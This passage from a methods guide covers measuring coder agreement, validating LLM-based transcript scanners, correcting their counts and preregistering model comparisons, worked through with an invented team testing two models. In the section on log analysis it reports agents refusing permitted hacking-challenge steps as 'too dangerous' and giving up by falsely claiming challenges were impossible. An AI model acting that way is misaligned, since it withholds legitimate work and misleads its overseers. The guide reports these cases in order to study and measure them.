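
Coder 1 marks 11 conversations and Coder 2 marks 9. If their decisions were unrelated, the chance of both marking a given conversation would be 11/60 × 9/60, or about 0.028. The chance of neither marking it would be 49/60 × 51/60, or about 0.694. Together these make 0.722, so:

κ = (0.933 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.76

The coders achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. For the pair who each marked just one conversation, but not the same one, kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

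The kappa of 0.76 is rough because it depends heavily on a few conversations. If Coder 2 had missed two more of the eight that both marked, kappa would have been 0.61. Agreement may also be lower on new conversations.

### When one category dominates

Kappa changes with how common the failure is, even if the coders disagree just as often. In each row below, Coder 1 alone marks three of 60 conversations and Coder 2 alone marks one:

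| Both mark | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 8 | 48 | 93% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 55 | 93% | 0.30 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* criticizes kappa on two grounds. First, coders may be right to give nearly every case the same label, but their kappa score doesn't reflect this. Second, the calculation treats coders as if they were guessing, which poorly describes people who read the material.

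Some researchers therefore prefer other measures, such as Gwet's AC1. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example in which all of the coders' agreements were on the same one of the two possible answers. AC1 stayed very close to the raw agreement, while kappa fell below zero.

I don't think AC1 would help the briefing-note team. In the last row of the table, it would be 0.93, although the coders agreed on one failure and disagreed about four. The low kappa is a better warning. It's safer still to publish all four counts with kappa, along with the share of the coders' marks that matched, which is 16 out of 20 in the running example and two out of six in the last row.

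### Other measures, and how high is high enough

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among three or more when everyone codes every conversation. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders, even if some of them skipped some conversations. It also suits ordered scales, because it can treat confusing "minor" with "severe" as a bigger disagreement than confusing "minor" with "moderate". For the running example, alpha is also 0.76.

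When a conversation can belong to several categories, the team should calculate agreement for each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking categories individually even when an overall figure exists, since high overall agreement can hide low agreement on one category.

Researchers have no firm threshold for acceptable agreement. A popular scale from 1977 calls scores from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its creators described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. Krippendorff asks for at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. By his standard, the team's 0.76 supports only tentative ones. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers choose a target and justify it before they start coding.

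The disagreements are more useful than the label. In the invented case, the three conversations that only Coder 1 marked all had drafts near the word limit. Coder 1 had counted the headings toward the limit and Coder 2 had not. The team can add a rule about headings to the codebook, but it needs to code new conversations to find out whether agreement has improved.

### Agreement in studies of agent failures

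Two studies from August 2026 show how much agreement varies. For *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave each of two AI agents half the information needed to solve a puzzle and let them talk. Four experts then answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 100 conversations:

| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the agents combine their information before deciding? | 0.69 |
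| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.65 |
| Did the receiving agent work through the answer again? | 0.57 |
| Could every claim be traced to information the agents had? | 0.40 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the last result to the difficulty of catching every invented detail in a long transcript, where overlooking one is enough to change the answer.

In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people independently coded 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using four categories adapted from MAST. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main category of each run, although pairs of coders agreed on it 90% of the time on average. When each category was measured separately, three had kappas between 0.69 and 0.72, and the fourth, repeated or stalled progress, had a kappa of 0.37.

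Repetition is hard to code because trying again is often sensible. Luan and colleagues counted a repeated step as a failure only once it was clear from the run that the plan couldn't work. They didn't count a first justified retry or a retry based on new information.

The 0.40 and the 0.62 are hard to compare directly because the two studies differed in their transcripts, number of coders and how common the failures were. The gaps within each study are more informative, since the same people read the same transcripts. Both teams had written guidance with worked examples, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the weak results. Coders struggled when they had to catch every instance of something, or decide when an ordinary action had become a fault.

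"Dropped instruction" has the first problem, because a coder must remember every lasting instruction while reading every later draft. The briefing-note team could make this easier by listing the instructions in each conversation before anyone judges the drafts.

Coders can also agree on a wrong annotation. In Luan and colleagues' study, a fourth person reviewed every run after the three coders had finished, and could overrule them. The three had given identical annotations for 210 runs, and the reviewer changed the annotations for 23 of these. Some of those changes may themselves have been mistakes.

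Recording coders' doubts as well as their labels is helpful. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. This is a reasonable way to produce reference labels, but it doesn't show that the coders would have agreed independently.

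### The case against measuring agreement

Many qualitative researchers object to agreement statistics altogether. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, treat a researcher's perspective as a resource for understanding the material. In their view, high agreement may show only that two people have learned to code alike.

McDonald and colleagues give further reasons to do without the statistics. In grounded theory, codes are a step towards a theory rather than a final result that needs testing. A researcher who has spent years in a community may see things that a second coder can't. Pressure to agree can also push out a minority reading that deserved attention. Of 251 papers from two human-computer interaction conferences that described their method of qualitative analysis, only 32 reported a measure of agreement between coders.

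But McDonald and colleagues see a strong argument for measuring agreement when the findings depend on how often something occurs. They also recommend it when several coders will divide the material, as they did when deciding which of 650 papers to include in their review. Two of them coded the same 30 papers and agreed on all of them, then coded another 70 with a kappa of 0.85 before splitting up the rest. They did not calculate agreement when checking whether a paper mentioned a particular method, because this took almost no interpretation.

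In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined how 919 publications cited those guidelines. They warn researchers against relying on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" instead of explaining how they reached their interpretations.

The objection seems right for some of the briefing-note team's work. If a participant in a think-aloud session calls model A "more careful", two researchers may understand the remark differently, and both readings could suggest something worth testing. Making them agree on one label would lose one of those ideas. But "B drops instructions in 10% of conversations" is a count. If another coder using the same codebook would have got 20%, readers need to know that before they blame the model. Braun and Clarke's point still applies to the count, because even perfect agreement doesn't show that the definition was good.

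### Seven steps for analysing many transcripts

Even with a dependable codebook, a team may have more transcripts than its members can read. Six people who each hold two conversations per working day will produce 1,200 transcripts in 100 working days. A language model can code all of them, but the team then has to check the model's coding as it would check a new coder's.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe how to do this. The guide's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and several other organisations. They use "scanner" for any automated way of finding a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword search to a prompted language model. Their running example concerns agents that refuse to do a task:

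| Step | In the guide's example | For the briefing-note team (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether a cybersecurity test worked as intended | Estimate how often each model drops instructions |
| 2. Prepare the transcripts | Remove incomplete runs and standardise the records | Remove model names and list the lasting instructions |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs and try a keyword search | Read the 60 exploratory conversations |
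| 4. Refine the question | Did refusals cause the failures? | Did a later draft break an instruction that an earlier draft followed? |
| 5. Build a scanner | Prompt a model to sort runs into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal | Prompt a model with the codebook entry |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a researcher's | Compare its labels with those of two coders |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model | Estimate a corrected rate for each model |

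In the example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched all the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases. But when they read further, they saw that models refused in many different ways, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

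A keyword search would be even less useful for finding dropped instructions, because a model that stops following a word limit usually won't mention it. A simple program is better than a language model for checking some instructions. It can count the words in a draft or look for bullet points, and it gives the same result every time. The team needs a language model to check instructions such as "don't name individual hospitals".

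Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with a prompted model. They had it read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and do the task later. In small trials, the model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so they clarified the prompt. The model then chose the correct one of the four categories for 99% of 400 human-labelled samples. The comparison also revealed agents that had given up by claiming the challenge was impossible, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include them.

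I expect a lower figure for most other failures, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a researcher on the project supplied the labels. The team also reran the scanner on the same validation set after changing the definition, so the second comparison did not use unseen material.

For less clear-cut behaviour, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who don't know the scanner's results or what the researchers hope to find. The raters should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because its misses will otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers have not yet settled how many transcripts a validation set needs.

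Dubois and colleagues also suggest asking the scanner to give an explanation before its verdict and to include the passage that supports the verdict, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. For a dropped instruction, the briefing-note team should ask for three passages: the instruction, a draft that followed it, and the draft that broke it. A person can check those in a minute. The team has to validate the whole setup again if it later switches to another model for the coding.

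### Four principles, and what model-based coders get wrong

Some of the same researchers also worked on *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), published in May, which proposes four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis has to establish.
2. Make sure the transcripts contain everything needed to establish it.
3. Write a rubric and check the resulting labels against human labels, preferably on transcripts that played no part in writing the rubric.
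4. Work out how the labels relate to success and failure.

Which coding errors matter depends on the purpose. Missed cases are the main danger when looking for an agent that deletes databases, because a person can check every flagged transcript by hand. When estimating a failure rate, both misses and false alarms matter.

The second principle matters because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, missing information often ruins an analysis. For example, a scanner can't check a briefing note for unsupported claims without the source document.

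For the fourth, they first compare how common a behaviour is in successful and failed runs, as Pitre and colleagues did with debates between agents. They warn against claiming without an experiment that the behaviour caused the failures.

The researchers tried the principles on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Some tasks looked suspicious because nearly every agent failed them, or because better agents failed them more often than weaker ones. The researchers reviewed tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

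They had also asked two models to find the faulty tasks. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. These counts give kappas of 0.44 and 0.60 against the manual labels. Newer models may do better, but the human labels were debatable too, since a separate manual review by researchers at Amazon agreed with them at a kappa of only 0.64.

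Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that model-based coding only creates another evaluation problem, because someone then has to check the model's coding. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their results only partly support this. The two models missed very little, but discarding every task they flagged would have thrown out a third or more of the sound tasks.

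### Correcting a model-based count

A team can correct its scanner's count of failures if it knows the scanner's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose the briefing-note team hand-codes 120 conversations that were not used to write the codebook or the scanner's prompt. Twenty contain a dropped instruction, and the scanner flags 16 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It also flags 5 of the other 100, so its specificity is 0.95. The team then runs the scanner on 1,200 new conversations, and it flags 150, or 12.5%.

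Some of those flags are correct and some are false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the team, that gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, so about 120 of the 1,200 conversations contain a dropped instruction. The scanner found roughly 96 of them, missed 24 and raised 54 false alarms. The correction gives a better estimate of the total, but it can't identify which flags are false alarms.

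It also makes the result look more exact than it is. Five false alarms in 100 conversations are compatible with a true specificity from about 0.89 to 0.98. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.80, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 13.5%. The team can calculate a proper interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the data and drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity.

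The estimate gets less stable as the scanner gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about cases where sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero, because the formula divides by this value. If it is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The human labels also affect the result. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) describes a model that labelled 23.3% of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency as educational. Correcting that figure with the study's final human labels gave 19.5%, while using only the first annotator's labels gave 12.7% and using only the second's gave 24.0%. A correction formula can't resolve disagreements between coders, so the team should check how well its coders agree before it checks the scanner against their labels.

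The team also needs to account for how it picked conversations for validation. Suppose it checks 50 of the 150 flagged conversations and 50 of the 1,050 unflagged ones, and finds 32 real failures in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents three, and each unflagged one represents 21, so the scanner catches about 96 failures out of 117, or 82%, rather than 32 out of 33. Without these weights, the formula would produce a failure rate below zero.

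Rare failures are the hardest to count. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), if one item in 1,000 violates policy and a scanner wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its flags will be false.

A scanner can also report no failures when some exist. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked customer transactions handled by AI agents. In one batch, it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover missed failures from a count of zero.

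Comparing A with B is also difficult because the scanner may not be equally accurate on both. Dubois and colleagues note that models used as graders can prefer longer outputs, or outputs from models like themselves. Suppose the scanner flags 12.5% of each model's conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both, but a specificity of 0.95 on A's and 0.98 on B's. The corrected rates are 10% for A and 13.5% for B, although the raw rates were equal.

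The team therefore has to validate the scanner separately on many conversations from each model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of a comparison separately, using 48 validation examples for each. The interval for the difference ran from about 15 percentage points in one direction to 20 in the other.

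## Choosing the prompts and fixing the test plan in advance

The briefing-note team now has a suspicion about B, a written definition of a dropped instruction, and coders who apply it fairly consistently. It still needs fresh conversations with both models, and whoever writes the user's side can decide the result without meaning to. Tester 1, who distrusts B, would probably write conversations like the ones in which B went wrong.

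To guard against this, the team can draw its prompts without considering how well either model is likely to do on them, and write down the rest of the test plan before running any tests.

### Drawing prompts from real work

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 445 language model benchmarks chose their tasks. Of these, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random. Convenient data can mislead even when it looks demanding. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic in such an exam simple, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model copes with larger ones. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, which means dividing the tasks into types and drawing some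 from each.

A list of all the notes the team produced is a better source of prompts than its chat history, which leaves out every note that someone chose to write without a model, much as METR's developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose the team wrote 200 notes in the past year: 120 updates to older notes, 50 new notes based on one source document, and 30 that combined several sources. A random draw of 40 in the same proportions contains 24 updates, 10 single-source notes and 6 multi-source notes.

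Six combined notes may be too few to learn much from. The team could draw equal numbers of each type instead, but it would have to weight the results by each type's share of its real workload. If B dropped an instruction in 10% of updates, 10% of single-source notes and 30% of combined notes, the plain average would be 17%, but the rate across the team's actual work would be 13%.

All six members should share the writing so that the test covers more than one person's way of asking. A random draw should decide who writes which conversation. If the original request survives, the writer should keep its wording, because people may write more carefully for a test than they do at work.

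But real requests are biased toward A, the model the team has been using. The team's members have learned to phrase things in ways that suit A, and their standing instructions may include lines that correct A's habits. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) show how much favorable wording can change a ranking. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, on 11 tasks with about 40 wordings of the instruction for each. When the fifth-place model got its best wording and the others kept their defaults, it rose to third. When one model got its best wording and the others got their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last.

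The second arrangement is an upper limit that nobody would reach by accident, and the models tested were small and weren't chatbots. The first could easily happen to a team that has spent a year adjusting its instructions to one model. The briefing-note team can either remove the lines it added for A or spend as long adjusting the instructions for B.

In a long conversation, a tester who is free to respond to each draft can push one model harder than the other. The team can prevent this by scripting every user message in advance. Later messages then have to make sense whatever the model has just written, as "add a paragraph on costs" usually does if the early drafts don't cover costs. They also mustn't conflict with the lasting instructions, or the coders will again argue about whether a request for more detail cancels a word limit. Scripts are less realistic because the user never notices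 a mistake or complains about it, but treating the models equally matters more when comparing them.

Some scripts should stay out of the main test. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers who classify text with a model to refine their prompts on one set of material and confirm them on another. The team needs the same separation because it will want to try out its scripts and fix mistakes before the main test. It could draw 60 notes instead of 40, use ten for this pilot, and leave another ten untouched until someone has a new hypothesis to check.

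Keeping material unused takes some discipline. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, had a registered second phase that was meant to use a fresh sample. The 600 items used were already in the main dataset, so the planned check on fresh material never happened. The paper discloses this and calls the second-phase results purely descriptive, which is the right way to handle it.

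### When the wording decides the winner

Even with the tasks fixed, the way people phrase them can reverse a comparison. Itzhak and colleagues showed this with 100 short Python problems from each of two coding benchmarks. They invented four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They had a language model rewrite each problem as each user might phrase it, adding context, constraints and a preferred style. As a control, they also reworded the problems neutrally, for example by putting "Perform the following task:" in front.

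Pairs of models then answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, language models judged the two answers from the user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity and tone. They compared each pair in both orders, in case they favoured whichever answer came first.

One pair consisted of GPT-5.1, then a leading OpenAI model, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller one. These are GPT-5.1's win rates on the first benchmark:

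| User | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Testers would have told beginners to avoid GPT-5.1 if they had pasted in the bare problems, but would have recommended it if they had written prompts the way a beginner does. The researchers read some of the answers and found a likely reason. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. Long explanations suit a beginner who hasn't asked for anything in particular, but GPT-5.1 presumably explained more when prompted to.

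The personalised prompts were also longer, so the researchers tried adding only one to three words, as in "Write a simple function". GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 0.03 to 0.16. These prompts were mostly shorter than the neutral rewordings, so length alone can't explain the effect. In a comparison between two sizes of Qwen3, however, the larger model's win rate for the beginner was 0.54 with both the original and the personalised prompts.

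The size of the reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. When a different model rewrote the problems and GPT-5.1 no longer served as a judge, its win rate for the beginner rose from 0.04 to only 0.40, so it still lost. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the change of judges made the reversal smaller, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the one original judge that wasn't also a contestant had given GPT-5.1 a win rate of 0.72 on the first set of rewrites. The new wording must have mattered too, which rather supports their main point.

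The reliability of the model judges is a bigger worry. Six graduate students checked a sample of the comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems but 50% of the time on the personalised prompts, where they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. The check of personalised prompts covered eight comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive and accept that the shift may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. So the experiment shows that wording can change which model the judges prefer, but not yet that real beginners would agree with them.

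The briefing-note team can learn from this without the exact numbers. If its members usually type half a page of background, testing with one-line requests could lead them to pick the wrong model.

### What to fix before the first run

Preregistration means making a timestamped record of the hypotheses, prompts, scoring and analysis before the data exist. It has long been required for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models should preregister them too.

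To show why, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 set-ups, each of which a researcher could defend. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, and cited three models that all showed the same result.

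Some of that spread may be real, since nine models can differ in how prone they are to anchoring, and a question about one quantity may be easier than one about another. The simulation doesn't separate these differences from the effects of arbitrary choices, and a reader who sees only one of the 2,430 results can't either.

Vaccaro argues that registration matters even when experiments are cheap, because the low cost lets researchers try set-ups until one works, and publishing the final code doesn't reveal the ones they abandoned. This is a reply to John Horton and colleagues, who wrote of registration that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The reasoning is that anyone who doubts the result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro's argument seems right for the briefing-note team, because nobody outside will rerun its test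 and Tester 1 could try another ten conversations in an afternoon.

A test plan starts with the exact version of each model and the dates of the runs. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) asked models to work out the laws of invented worlds. After every call, the software compared the returned model name with the registered one and stopped if they differed. That check misses changes made under the same name, so a team should also mix its runs of the models over the same few days instead of finishing one model first.

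The plan should give every prompt word for word, including the system prompt, because a summary would hide small changes in wording that can affect the results. Lin cites a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

Settings include randomness, reasoning effort, length limits, memory and access to tools. Testers can also say in advance which changes they will accept. The plan for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair* (2026) named the graphics card and driver, allowed one change of both before a certain point, and required the study to stop if either changed later. The researchers needed that one change, and because the plan allowed it, they didn't have to decide on the spot whether it was acceptable.

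Both models need the same number of runs and the same rule for retries. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) had models sort texts into two categories. If a reply had no valid label, they tried once more with the same settings, and dropped the item if the second reply was also invalid. The briefing-note team should retry only when a technical fault prevents a reply, because it wants to count bad drafts.

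Excluding even a few results can change which model wins a close comparison. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model came first. In both votes, someone had preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of a version of GPT-4, so an analyst could easily have excluded them as mistakes. Removing two votes would not change the top ranking if the leading models were far apart, but a team rarely needs a careful test in that case.

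Scoring rules have to cover disagreements between judges. Zhang used two language models as judges and registered a rule that a person would review every disagreement if the models disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs. The team should also try out its scoring on pilot data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports an error in its scoring program that created a false gap of 48 percentage points, which the researchers found only by reading the raw replies next to the scores.

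Fixed prompts alone don't prevent arguments about scoring, as one public bet showed. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw detailed scenes that the best models of 2022 got wrong. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, given ten tries at each prompt, the model got every detail right at least once for three of the five.

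Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet. But Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so the person running the prompts had swapped the human figures for robots. Vitor and many readers also disputed whether the winning pictures matched the prompts. Alexander accepted that he had announced the win too early, and a newer OpenAI model settled the bet in his favour in 2025. The two had fixed the prompts, the number of tries, the pass mark and the deadline, but hadn't settled what to do if someone had to alter a prompt, or how clearly a picture had to show each detail.

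The plan should name one main outcome. With twenty main outcomes, two equally good models are more likely than not to show a misleading gap on at least one, as in the earlier example. The plan can list other outcomes as secondary, and the report should give the results for all of them.

A stopping rule sets when testing ends. Suppose A and B are equally good and every script produces a winner. A tester who checks the score after each script and stops as soon as B is behind has an 87% chance of stopping within 40 scripts. If the tester always runs all 40, B has a 44% chance of finishing behind.

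Finally, Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. This is the main defence against researchers who try many set-ups and register only one that worked. It depends on honesty, but making a false statement on the record is riskier for a researcher than leaving something out.

Others need to be able to check that the plan hasn't changed. Zhang stored a hash of each plan, which is a short code, computed from the text, that changes if anyone edits a single character. Corrections went into a new version, and the old one stayed available. Public registries such as AsPredicted and OSF also record the date. A team making an internal decision can email the plan to a colleague who isn't involved. The team should then log any departures from the plan, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did when its main statistical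 method changed.

### Registering a plan before the model exists

When a model is already available, researchers can secretly run a test on it before writing their "preregistration". Thomas and colleagues propose a way to prevent this when researchers use language models to label data. The researchers use current models to settle their prompts, settings and analysis, then register that procedure along with precise rules for which future models will count. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it. Because that model didn't exist when they registered their prompts, they can't have tuned the prompts to it.

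To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used questions with known answers. They asked models which of 100 peer reviews an AI had written. The correct answer was none, because the reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots were widely available. They also gave the models 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories, though on average neither day did. They tried 11 set-ups, some with slanted prompts, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a set-up as a successful manipulation if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

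For each successful manipulation, they checked whether the same set-up also worked on the next model to be released. In the review task, 17 of 23 set-ups (73.9%) failed to carry over, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the model before it failed on Grok 4.20.

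The diary figure needs care because the threshold was low. Someone who labelled 100 pairs by tossing a coin would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A result that passed by luck would fail a second test about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% that the protocol blocked. The comparison is rough, since models don't answer at random, but it suggests that many of the blocked results were flukes rather than prompts that worked on one model and not on the next. Registration should stop flukes too, though retesting the same old model on a new sample of diaries might have stopped nearly as many.

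Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 set-ups, and a researcher free to search would have found one that worked. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did on a second try. The median gap between releases was about ten days, so the wait would have been short.

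All of this concerns models used as measuring instruments. The researcher is studying reviews or diaries, and any competent model should give the same answer, so a new model is a fair check on the old one. The briefing-note team is evaluating B itself, so finding that B's successor follows every instruction wouldn't show that B does. The team also can't wait for a model that isn't among its options.

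Testers can still commit to a plan before the evidence exists when a model is already out, but the unseen evidence has to come from new prompts. The 40 scripts therefore serve the same purpose as the unreleased model does for Thomas and colleagues. They protect less well, because a dishonest tester could run them early without anyone knowing.

The full protocol does fit two other situations. If the team later uses a language model to code its transcripts, that model is an instrument, and the team could register the coding prompt and apply it with the next release after checking it against human coders again. If the team expects to face the same choice with each new version from a supplier, it can register a test for the successor now. Because the scripts will be fixed before the model appears, no one will be able to say that the team chose them to make it look good or bad.

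### Leaving room to explore

Surprises make hands-on testing worthwhile, and Vaccaro says that registering a plan doesn't forbid testers from pursuing them, so long as they label the results as exploratory. For example, a tester could follow up something strange that B does in the third conversation. A surprise that then survives a registered follow-up is more convincing than one that somebody presents as if they had expected it.

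A badly designed plan is a harder problem. If the conversations are too short for either model to drop anything, running 400 of them will waste time. Vaccaro suggests registering the plan in stages, with rules written beforehand for what the first stage's results may change. One example is to lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and to switch to harder questions if it rises above 90%.

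The briefing-note team could run its ten pilot scripts once on each model. If fewer than two of the 20 conversations contain a dropped instruction, the team would lengthen every script from 12 user messages to 20. The rule uses the combined total for both models, and whoever applies it shouldn't see each model's count. Otherwise the team could end up adjusting the scripts until B looks worse.

Even with staging, testers will have some good ideas too late to include them in the plan. For example, someone may notice halfway through the main test that both models handle tables badly, when the plan has no outcome for that. The tester can write it down and use the ten reserve scripts to check it.

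### The briefing-note team's plan

In this invented case, the pilot produced three conversations with a dropped instruction out of 20, so the scripts stayed at 12 messages. The team then emailed this plan to a colleague in another department:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does B drop instructions more often than A in long conversations? |
| Expectations | Tester 1 expects B to do worse. The others have no firm view. |
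| Models | A and B, with exact version names attached, through the suppliers' programming interfaces. Stop if a version name changes. |
| Scripts | 40, attached word for word: 24 updates, 10 single-source notes, 6 combined notes. Six authors. Each script has 12 user messages, with three lasting instructions in the first two. |
| System prompt | Briefing-note instructions, version 4, for both models. The team has removed the lines it had added to correct A's habits. |
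| Settings | Reasoning effort medium, web search off, memory off. Full list attached. |
| Runs | Five per script on each model, 400 conversations in all, in random order over three days |
| Retries | Up to two, only when a technical fault prevents a reply. Log each one. |
| Exclusions | Only conversations that still can't finish after two retries. Refusals and cut-off drafts stay in. |
| Scoring | Codebook entry for "dropped instruction". A program counts words and finds bullet points. Two coders who don't know the model judge the other instructions, and a third person settles disagreements. Tester 1 does not code. |
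| Main outcome | For each script, the share of the five runs with at least one dropped instruction. Average this over the 40 scripts for each model and subtract A's figure from B's. |
| Difference that would matter | 10 percentage points |
| Secondary outcomes | Instructions never followed, lost content, and results for each type of note |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 400 conversations. Nobody compares the models before then. |
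| Pilot history | 60 exploratory conversations suggested the question. Ten pilot scripts, run once on each model, led the team to reword two unclear messages. |
| Changes | Add a dated note. Leave the original text in place. |

The team included "instructions never followed" because the codebook's definition of the main outcome counts only instructions that a model follows at first and later drops. A model that ignored the word limit from the start would therefore look better than one that kept to it for ten messages before dropping it. If B does better on the main outcome but ignores more instructions altogether, the team will need to see both figures.

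Running each script five times shows how much a model varies on the same conversation, but the 200 runs still cover only 40 scripts. If one script is hard for B, all five runs may fail for the same reason. The plan therefore averages the runs of each script first, so that each script counts equally.

The test involves 4,800 user messages, too many to paste into a web page by hand, so a program sends them directly to the models. But the team does its daily work in the suppliers' web applications, which may trim long conversations or add their own text. The team therefore picked ten of the 40 scripts at random and will also run each by hand in the web applications, once per model. These twenty conversations are too few to measure a small difference, but they might show that an application loses the early instructions in nearly every conversation, whichever model it uses.

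## Running blinded side-by-side comparisons

The registered test counts only dropped instructions, so it leaves out most of what makes a briefing note good. A model might sometimes exceed a word limit and still write the note people prefer.

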